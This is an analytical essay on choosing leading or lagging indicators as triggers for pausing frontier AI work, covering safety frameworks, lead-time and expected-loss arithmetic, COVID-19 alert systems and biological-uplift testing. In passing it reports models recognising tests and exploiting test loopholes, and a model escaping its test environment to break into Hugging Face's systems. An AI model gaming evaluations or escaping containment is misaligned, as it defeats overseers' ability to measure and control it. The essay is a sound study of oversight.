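# Leading and lagging indicators as triggers for pausing frontier AI development

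## What makes an indicator leading or lagging

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a handful of companies do most of it. A pause is a deliberate stop or slowdown in some part of that work. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would hold back its newest model for six weeks while it strengthened safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had paused training during the summer. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

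A pause trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges someone to stop or slow specified AI work. It has four parts: an indicator, which is whatever someone measures or records; a threshold, which is the value or finding that activates the trigger; a decision-maker, who judges whether the threshold has been met; and an action that must follow if it has.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all four: an indicator, a threshold, a decision process and an action. For cyberattacks, the indicator is a model's performance in tests. The top threshold, Critical, is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and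 a board committee oversees them. The action is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document in August 2026.

Anthropic set a looser condition for extending its November delay. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, kept the option of extending it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That statement specifies a decision-maker, an action and a date, but nobody outside the company could tell from it when the threshold had been reached.

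Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends as much on what is being paused as on the evidence. A pause can stop a training run, the use of a model inside the company, or its release to the public. Anthropic's pause applied to general release, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Withholding a release keeps a model away from criminals who would use it, but doesn't prevent the model from breaking out of its developer's test environment. OpenAI has separate rules for these cases. At the High level, one below Critical, a model with strong hacking skills needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's rules stop development only at the Critical level.

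### Leading and lagging relative to a named harm

Economists first classified statistics as leading or lagging by whether they turned before or after the business cycle, and industrial safety specialists later borrowed the terms. Classifying indicators for a pause trigger starts with specifying the reference harm, which is the harm the trigger is meant to prevent. A leading indicator is a measurement or forecast, such as a test score, that can change before that harm occurs. A lagging indicator is a record, such as an incident report, of harm, misuse or failure that has already occurred.

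A failure that has already happened may still come well before the harm one cares about, which can make it hard to classify as leading or lagging. This problem arose in industrial safety about twenty years ago. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Hopkins (2009) examined two influential documents, an inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and found that neither used the terms consistently. If an alarm fails during a routine test, the failure is leading evidence by the guide's formal definition, because a scheduled check found it. But elsewhere the guide describes lagging indicators as signs that a safety outcome has failed, which would make the same failure lagging. An AI company gets this kind of evidence when its red team, the people it asks to attack its own model, gets past a safeguard.

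The most disputed cases are near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper on industrial hazards, classes them as lagging because a near miss is the unwanted outcome of a barrier that has already failed. A near miss does lag the barrier's failure, but it can still be an early sign of a larger harm, such as an explosion. The British guide partly accounted for this by defining leading and lagging indicators separately for each control in a plant.

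Hopkins reports that BP's Texas City refinery had 399 leaks and spills in 2002 and 607 in 2004, before the explosion in March 2005. Each leak was a lagging indicator of an equipment failure and a leading indicator of the explosion. BP had the figures but didn't treat them as an important measure, so in effect it had an indicator with no threshold or action attached. It rewarded a low injury rate instead. The site's rate was a third of the industry average, but it mostly reflected falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with the risk of a refinery explosion.

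The labels "leading" and "lagging" are worth keeping for pause triggers, provided that each comes with a named harm. Work has to stop before that harm occurs, so a trigger that comes after it is no use. For a plant manager comparing one year with the next, the order matters less, and Hopkins seems right to conclude that the labels hardly matter as long as the measures track whether the controls work.

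### From compute to catastrophe

The harms at issue usually develop in stages. A company uses computing power, or compute, to train a model. The model gains a capability, and perhaps a tendency to use it in harmful ways. A safeguard fails, then there is a near miss, and then harm on a small scale. The last stage is catastrophe, roughly on the scale of what OpenAI defines as severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

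| Step | Example indicator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of calculations in a training run | What the model will be able to do |
| Capability | Score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws | Whether anyone, or the model itself, will put the skill to bad use |
| Dangerous tendency | How often a model cheats on tests, or behaves differently when it recognises one | Whether safeguards would stop it |
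| Failed safeguard | Share of attempts that get past a model's filters | Whether real attackers will manage it too |
| Near miss | A model's escape from a test environment that staff catch before any damage | Whether they would catch the next one |
| Limited harm | Count of real cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI | How much worse it could get |
| Catastrophe | Deaths and economic losses | Nothing that a pause could still prevent |

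For cyberattacks, evidence now exists at most of these steps. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Much of the other evidence appears in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The report found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before but still at a relatively high rate, and that criminal and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. It also found that capability gains come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which makes the compute spent on initial training a weaker guide than it once was. The evidence for biological weapons is much thinner. It consists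 mainly of what models can do in tests and of developers' statements that they could not rule out their models helping novices.

A trigger tied to an earlier step in the chain leading to the reference harm gives more lead time, the interval between the trigger firing and that harm. It also raises the chance of a false alarm, in which the trigger fires without real danger, because more steps must follow before the harm occurs and any of them may not happen. A missed alarm is the opposite error, in which the trigger does not fire despite real danger.

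Hopkins's rule of thumb is to count harmful events where they are common enough to yield a rate, and otherwise to move upstream from the harm only as far as the first thing that happens often enough to count. This is a sensible default, and it favours lagging indicators wherever they exist. But it assumes that we can let harmful events accumulate, and we can't do that for the risks OpenAI tracks closely. OpenAI lists a capability among them only if the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or irremediable.

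The chain is also a simplification. For example, a criminal can misuse a capable model that has no bad tendencies of its own. Leveson's *A systems approach*, a paper on leading indicators in engineering, uses a model of accidents that allows for more complex causes than failed components and chains of events. A trigger that required the steps to occur in order could miss a catastrophe that skipped some of them.

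Whether an event is leading or lagging depends on whose harm is being considered. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in lagged a security failure at OpenAI, whose test environment had not contained the model. For Hugging Face, the break-in was the harm. It would count as leading for people concerned about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Such incidents are usually called lagging because they record something that has already happened. This label is convenient as long as one remembers that they may also precede something worse. OpenAI uses both labels within its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

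### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Most of the pause triggers that developers have published are in safety frameworks, company policies that link a model's capabilities or risks to required actions. These frameworks center on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer adds specified security, access controls and monitoring.

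METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both.

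Anthropic's first framework introduced the promise to pause. It tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and required a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that there was always an exception. The 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

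In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. Its main argument was that a developer that slows down alone will fall behind, perhaps leaving less responsible developers in front. Williams and Freund also give a second reason, which bears directly on the choice of indicators. Crossing a capability threshold could require very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. On balance they prefer that it admit this than make a promise it would not keep, though they worry that other developers will treat the change as an excuse. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The November delay looks like a use of that freedom rather than a response to a trigger.

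### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because AI capabilities change fast while evidence about their effects arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the dilemma more sharply, saying that early measures might prove unnecessary and that waiting might make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly.

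That edition also described early-warning systems as a partial solution. Some require specific measures once new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to produce evidence of safety before release. A rule-out standard is similar to the second kind because it treats a threshold as crossed unless tests show that it has not been. Several developers did something similar in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

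Demands for proof are not always neutral. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect certain risks, and that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. These precedents are a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but they don't show whether a given warning about AI is correct. The paper's first recommendation is that governments actively seek the evidence.

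Choosing a pause trigger plausibly involves a trade-off, because leading indicators are early but disputable, while lagging indicators are firm but late. Most people who think about pausing start from something like this view, but both claims about the indicators need checking.

A leading indicator gives early warning only if it is triggered. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models recognise when they are being tested. If that happens, the first sign of danger might be an incident.

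Experience in industry gives some support to the idea that lagging indicators are harder to manipulate than leading ones. Hopkins observed that a manager can improve a measure of safety activity without lying, by shortening a training course so that more people can take it, whereas understating a rate of equipment failure takes some dishonesty. Lagging indicators still require someone to record the failures, however. AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information.

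How late an indicator can arrive and still be useful depends on the harm. Hopkins cites research which found that virtually every major industrial accident had warning signs and would not have happened had the organisation responded to them. If AI catastrophes follow the same pattern, near misses and small harms may arrive in time for a pause to help. But they will arrive too late if a capable model can go from its first serious failure to irreversible damage in a single step. Much of the case for acting on leading indicators depends on how likely that is.

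## How much warning is enough, and what errors cost

A warning comes early enough if the people who receive it can still prevent the harm. How early it must come depends on how fast the capability is growing and how long the response takes. A trigger that leaves time to spare today can leave none if progress speeds up.

### The lead-time formula

Suppose that evaluators can score a capability on some scale, and that the score doubles every *d* months. A trigger fires when the score reaches *x*, and danger begins at a higher score, *y*. After *t* more months the score is *x* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *y* and solving for *t* gives the lead time:

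lead time = *d* × log₂(*y*/*x*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger, and each doubling takes *d* months. For the trigger to work, the lead time must exceed the response time, which is how long people need to test the model, analyse the results, decide what to do and stop.

Say the capability doubles every four months, and the developer sets the trigger at one eighth of the danger level. Getting from one eighth to the whole takes three doublings, so the lead time is 12 months. If the response takes six months, the developer has six to spare. But if the doubling time falls to two months, the three doublings take only six months, and the response uses up all of them. (These numbers are for illustration; measured doubling times come later, with forecast triggers.)

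The formula also gives the highest level at which a trigger still works, which is *y* divided by 2^(*T*/*d*), where *T* is the response time. With a six-month response, that is about 35% of the danger level if the capability doubles every four months, one eighth if it doubles every two months, and one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. A quicker response helps more when progress is faster. Cutting a month from the response lets the developer set the trigger 19% higher if the capability doubles every four months, and twice as high if it doubles every month.

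Steady doubling is an optimistic assumption. If three successive doublings take four months, two months and one month, the lead time is seven months rather than 12, and the developer has only one month to spare. Capability also rises in steps, because developers train and test one model at a time. If one model scores just below the trigger and its successor scores eight times as high, the developer reaches the trigger and the dangerous level at the same time.

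A harder problem is that nobody knows where danger begins. Suppose the developer's estimate of *y* could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. A factor of four is two doublings, or eight months if each doubling takes four, so the lead time could be anything from 4 to 20 months. At the low end, danger begins two months before the response is complete. To complete the response in time even then, the developer would have to lower the trigger from one eighth of its estimate to about one eleventh. But if danger really begins at the high end, the lower trigger would be reached 22 months ahead, and many people would call that a false alarm. With a two-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be one thirty-second of the estimate to guard against the low end.

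The formula also assumes that evaluators notice as soon as a model crosses the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled what happens when tests can miss the crossing. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and gave the tests a detection rate *k*. If *k* is constant, the chance that the crossing is still undetected when a model is *z* units past the threshold is e^(−*kz*). In their first comparison, danger grows by one unit per time step, and one set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. On average, the better tests reveal the crossing half a step late and the weaker ones 1.5 steps late. If each step were a four-month doubling, the weaker tests would reveal the crossing six months late on average, which is all the time the developer had to spare in the first example.

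Next, Bova and colleagues made testing sparse above level 6, to represent evaluators who lacked the resources to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing entirely rose to about 10% for the better tests and 40% for the weaker ones. When they moved the threshold up into the sparsely tested range, it was more than 80% for both. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model can't be used to study false alarms because its tests never overstate the danger. The results still show why a developer needs tests beyond the threshold as well as a good test at it: they provide later chances to notice that a model has crossed.

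Deciding how to respond to a warning also takes time. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, because people facing a tight deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

### Pricing false and missed alarms

How low to set a trigger depends on how much harm false alarms and missed alarms do. Suppose the next stage of development has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it would cause 1,000 units of harm, all of which a pause would prevent if it started in time. The pause itself would cause a loss of 40 units.

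A leading trigger fires in 90% of dangerous cases, early enough to prevent all the harm, but also in 20% of safe ones. An incident trigger fires in 99% of dangerous cases and only 1% of safe ones, but by then only a share *a* of the harm is still avoidable. The table compares the expected losses from each trigger with those from never pausing and from always pausing, first for a harm of 1,000 and then for 100.

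| Policy | Expected loss, harm of 1,000 | Expected loss, harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 100 | 10 |
| Always pause | 40 | 40 |
| Leading trigger | 20.8 | 11.8 |
| Incident trigger | 104.3 − 99*a* | 14.3 − 9.9*a* |

For the larger harm, the leading trigger's loss of 20.8 has two parts. It misses one danger in ten, which adds 10% × 10% × 1,000 = 10. It also fires 27% of the time (9% in dangerous cases and 18% in safe ones), and at a loss of 40 per pause, this adds 10.8. The incident trigger's loss is 1 from missed dangers, 99 × (1 − *a*) from harm that comes too early to avoid, and 4.3 from pauses.

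The incident trigger is therefore the better choice only if *a* exceeds about 84%. Making it more accurate would hardly help, because even with no missed or false alarms, *a* would have to exceed 83%. The choice depends mainly on how much of the harm lies ahead when the first incident comes to light. For AI-assisted fraud, that share could be close to 100%, because the harm is spread over many small cases and the first few hundred account for little of it. For a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, it could be far lower.

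Two-thirds of the leading trigger's alarms are false, but it has the lowest expected loss of any policy unless *a* is high. I suspect this policy would be hard to defend in practice.

A developer would pause unnecessarily twice for every danger it averted, and each time its critics could cite the previous false alarm.

With a harm of 100, the ranking changes. The leading trigger is now slightly worse than no trigger, and the incident trigger is better than no trigger if *a* exceeds about 44%. The leading trigger breaks even at a harm of 120, three times the cost of a pause, because it takes three pauses to stop one real danger. Only the ratio of harm to pause cost matters, so the leading trigger is also slightly worse than no trigger if the harm is 1,000 and a pause costs 400.

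The two columns can describe the same danger from different points of view. If a company would bear only a tenth of the harm from its model but the full cost of pausing, the right column shows its own losses and the left column shows society's, which are ten times larger wherever harm gets through. That company could rationally drop a leading trigger that society should want it to keep. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) similarly conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that firms adopt AI at an inefficient pace when they don't bear all of the social damage.

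The case for the leading trigger also depends heavily on how good the tests are. With a harm of 1,000, each extra percentage point of missed dangers adds 0.96 to the expected loss, while each extra point of false alarms adds 0.36. If the trigger caught only 60% of dangers, as with the weaker tests in the sparse-testing example, its expected loss would be 49.6, and always pausing would be better. The trigger has to catch about 70% of dangers to break even with always pausing. If its lead time is shorter than the response time, some of the harm it catches is no longer avoidable, as with an incident trigger.

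### Waiting when harm cannot be undone

These expected losses leave out the value of what people might learn during a pause. Two economics papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974), introduced the idea that waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and better information may come. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

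Waiting for more evidence can be better than releasing a model now, even when releasing it now is worthwhile on average. Suppose that release brings a benefit of 50 if the model is safe and an irreversible loss of 300 if it is not, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 = 15, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a delay would reveal whether the model is safe, at a loss of 10, the developer could wait and release only a safe model, for an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35.

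The result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 20, immediate release would be worth 43, more than waiting. If the delay taught the developer nothing, waiting would be worth only 5. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

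The main dispute is over where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same kind of assumption about AI and conclude that society should adopt it gradually. But if people discover harms only by using a technology, a pause also delays that discovery.

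Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, built a two-period model around this objection. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period, and if AI is harmful, wider adoption makes the harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the possible damage is 5, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of damage were below 20%. A planner who learns by adopting, and can withdraw later, would adopt it if the chance were below about 32%.

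If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial on balance should adopt it more slowly than if there were no chance to learn, but one who expects it to be harmful may still want a limited trial, in case the results are good enough to justify wider adoption. Gans also considers laboratory learning, which provides information without any adoption. This kind of learning is never a reason to speed up, and it favours delay for an optimistic planner who cannot reverse course.

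This distinction roughly matches the one between incident triggers, which rely on learning from use, and capability triggers, which rely on learning from laboratory tests. Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as misinformation or lost jobs. In his model, damage is proportional to adoption, so a small trial can do only a little damage. That assumption fails if a single copy of a model could cause a catastrophe, and people may then learn of the danger only when the catastrophe happens.

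Pausing also has irreversible effects. One is that it uses up a developer's or country's lead over its rivals, which limits how long the pause can last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If the leader spends some of those months pausing for a false alarm, it has less time to pause for a real one.

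Gan also shows how a pause can come too late to help. His model covers an 18-month period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the danger comes from running the current model, and some from training a stronger one. A pause stops the second kind but not the first. The value of a short pause, per month, is therefore

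*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger from running the current model while they work.

Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts that chance to 15%. The value of pausing falls as development proceeds and is negative by about month 17, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come. If the computing power goes to customers instead of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile around month 15.

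A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings go out of date. When Gan assumed that productivity tripled and half the knowledge faded, the best time to start moved to month 9. Starting then instead of immediately lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the direction of these results deserves more weight than the percentages.

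Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats delay as much more harmful. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, a pattern that *Marginal Revolution's Optimal timing for superintelligence (2026)* quotes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That would favour a trigger close to the danger level, with all the timing problems that follow. Bostrom warns in a note on the paper that the analysis leaves out other important factors, including how to minimise existential risk, so it doesn't settle when to pause all things considered.

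### Staged alerts during COVID-19

Epidemics offer a test of the timing argument, because infections grow exponentially and many governments set numerical triggers for restrictions. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments imposed strong distancing measures. The measures typically took at least nine days to affect the data, since people take time to develop symptoms and reach hospital. Cases could therefore double three times, growing eightfold, before anyone saw whether a measure had worked.

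British government advisers had assumed a doubling time of five to six days, which would have meant only about a threefold rise. They revised that estimate after a meeting on 20 March 2020, and the first national lockdown followed within days. Pellis and colleagues also pointed out that doubling hospital capacity would give only three more days. By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that doubles the level of AI capability that is safe gives one more doubling time.

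A delay in acting can do as much harm as a delay in measuring. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand* projected that waiting two weeks in Austin, Texas, would bring peak demand forward by four weeks and leave the area short of intensive-care beds. The city issued a stay-at-home order on 24 March 2020 and then needed a rule for when to lock down again.

Duque, Morton and colleagues looked for the rule that would protect hospitals with the fewest days of lockdown (*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, 2020). They simulated the epidemic 300 times, with a lockdown starting whenever the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions passed a threshold. The best thresholds were 80 admissions until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, with an average of 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. A threshold of 50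 also protected hospitals but required more than 150 extra days. Higher thresholds let the number of patients exceed capacity.

The choice of reference harm made a large difference. Duque and colleagues designed the trigger to protect hospital capacity, and it would have done little to reduce infections beyond what that required. The projected death toll under the best rule was 2,929, almost the same as the 2,957 with no further lockdowns, although the second figure excludes extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. A continuous lockdown would have kept deaths to about 81.

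In a second study, *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) compared different indicators. They modelled four levels of restrictions in Austin over 12 months, with each level costing ten times as much per day as the one below. They searched for the cheapest thresholds that gave at least a 95% chance of staying within intensive-care capacity, then tested these on 300 new simulations. For comparison, they tested a two-level version, a French rule based on intensive-care occupancy, and a Harvard Global Health Institute rule based on new cases.

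| Policy | Condition for the strictest level | Median days at that level | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four levels | Over 120 hospital admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two levels | Over 90 hospital admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| French rule | COVID-19 patients in over 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard rule | Over 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

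The French rule used intensive-care occupancy, the last of these indicators to change, and led to more lockdown and far more risk than the optimised four-level rule. The Harvard rule used new cases, the earliest indicator, and prevented every overflow but needed three times as much lockdown. The four-level rule used hospital admissions, which fall in between. This comparison doesn't establish that an intermediate indicator is best, because Yang and colleagues tuned the admission thresholds to Austin, while the other two rules came from elsewhere. Some of the difference may come from the tuning.

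The comparison between two and four levels doesn't have this problem, because both used admissions and had optimised thresholds. Adding milder restrictions cut the time in lockdown from 65 days to 14, with only slightly more risk. For AI, this suggests that a developer could accept an earlier trigger if the first response were less disruptive than halting all development, such as delaying a release.

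Austin used a version of this system. In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, and the city lowered its thresholds in response. It moved to the strictest level on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. The trigger had worked, but "just barely", as Yang and colleagues put it. The city could correct its thresholds because hospitals could count their beds and staff, but an AI developer has no comparable way to find out that danger begins 40% lower than it thought.

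An earlier indicator can also be more reliable. *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making* (Toh, Runge and colleagues, 2023) simulated a sudden rise in transmission and recorded when each indicator raised an alarm. One indicator was a count of people with recent mild symptoms at testing sites, which picks up infections sooner than hospital data. In a population of 2.5 million, a count that captured at least 20% of mild cases raised the alarm two to six days before hospital admissions did, with fewer false alarms. Hospital occupancy gave no false alarms but was the last to respond.

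The false alarms came mainly from small counts. When the count captured only 5% of mild cases, 27 to 28% of simulations produced an alarm before transmission had risen. Hospital admissions produced false alarms in 17 to 18% of simulations, even though they are a later indicator, because few infected people become ill enough to be admitted. In a population of 5 million, both rates fell to 1 or 2%. Toh and colleagues still advise checking any one indicator against others, but their results suggest that better measurement can make a warning earlier and more reliable. For AI, better measurement would mean more tests, and more runs of each test, around the threshold.

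Faster measurement can also make the response less restrictive. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulation in which cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%.

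## Triggers that fire on capability tests

Most triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks are capability triggers, which fire on what a model can do in tests. These tests are the closest thing developers have to the daily admissions counts available to hospitals in Austin. One example of a capability trigger is OpenAI's 2026 finding that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Based on the figures in the last section, a leading trigger has to catch about 70% of dangers before it beats pausing every time. It is hard to say how close real tests come to that, since most of the dangers they are meant to detect haven't happened yet.

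### From a threat to a verdict

Biological weapons are a good example, because researchers have checked some of the tests against real laboratory work. Setting a trigger starts with identifying a threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

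No developer can directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so testers choose tasks that stand in for parts of that work. The cheapest tests are sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. *ABC-Bench* (2026) goes further by using multi-step tasks that require both biology and software skills. The closest but slowest substitute is to watch novices work in a real laboratory with a model's help, on tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

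Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may refuse a question, or answer badly at first and well after more prompting, and a determined criminal would keep prompting. Testers therefore switch off safety filters, give the model tools, prompt it to reason step by step, or collect many answers and keep the best. Anthropic's original policy set aside a fixed 1% of compute for this. Under the 2024 revision, testers were instead supposed to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary.

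A score has to be compared with a baseline. Evaluators can compare a model with experts to see whether it has expert knowledge. They can also measure how much the model helps novices, which specialists call uplift, by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. Uplift is a more direct measure of the threat, but measuring it requires an experiment with people, whereas a developer can rerun a question set on every new model.

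Models improve between tests, so the trigger has to be set at a margin below the danger level. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. With a test at every fourfold increase, the sixfold margin leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare.

Anthropic dropped its numerical margin in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. Any margin depends on a forecast of how fast scores will rise, which can be based on trends such as the growing length of the tasks models can finish.

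Finally, someone has to decide whether the test results meet the trigger. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make that decision. If the evidence is mixed, their decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

### The rule-out standard

An ordinary threshold lets work continue until tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas a rule-out standard requires the developer to show that it isn't. Anthropic adopted a version of the rule-out standard in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

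The two standards conflict only when the results are inconclusive, as they were in the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

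Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but so few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

A trigger that required proof of uplift would not have fired on this result. A rule-out trigger would have fired if set at a doubling of the success rate, which lies inside the interval, but not if set at a tripling. Whether a trigger fires on the same nine successes therefore depends on the standard and on how much uplift counts as dangerous, which developers rarely specify. A much larger trial would help. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

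The rule-out standard also gives a developer a reason to pay for better tests, because a weak test cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Under an ordinary threshold, a weak test is convenient for the developer, since work continues when the test fails to detect the capability.

It is very hard to prove that a general-purpose model lacks an ability, so as models improve, a rule-out trigger will probably fire eventually and then stay on. That is tolerable when the required action causes little disruption. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and later described the cost as reasonable. Halting development is far more disruptive, so the same standard of proof is much harder to accept as a trigger for a pause.

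### Why the models helped so little

The trial's result was surprising given how well models were doing on written tests. One of the trial's organisers reported in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's outcome. According to the METR post, the result surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

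The models seemed to help a little. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

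The gap between the written tests and the laboratory has two main explanations, with opposite implications for capability triggers. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only by practice. In that case, written tests overstate the danger and will continue to do so. The other is that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough, in which case the reassuring laboratory results will stop holding as models improve.

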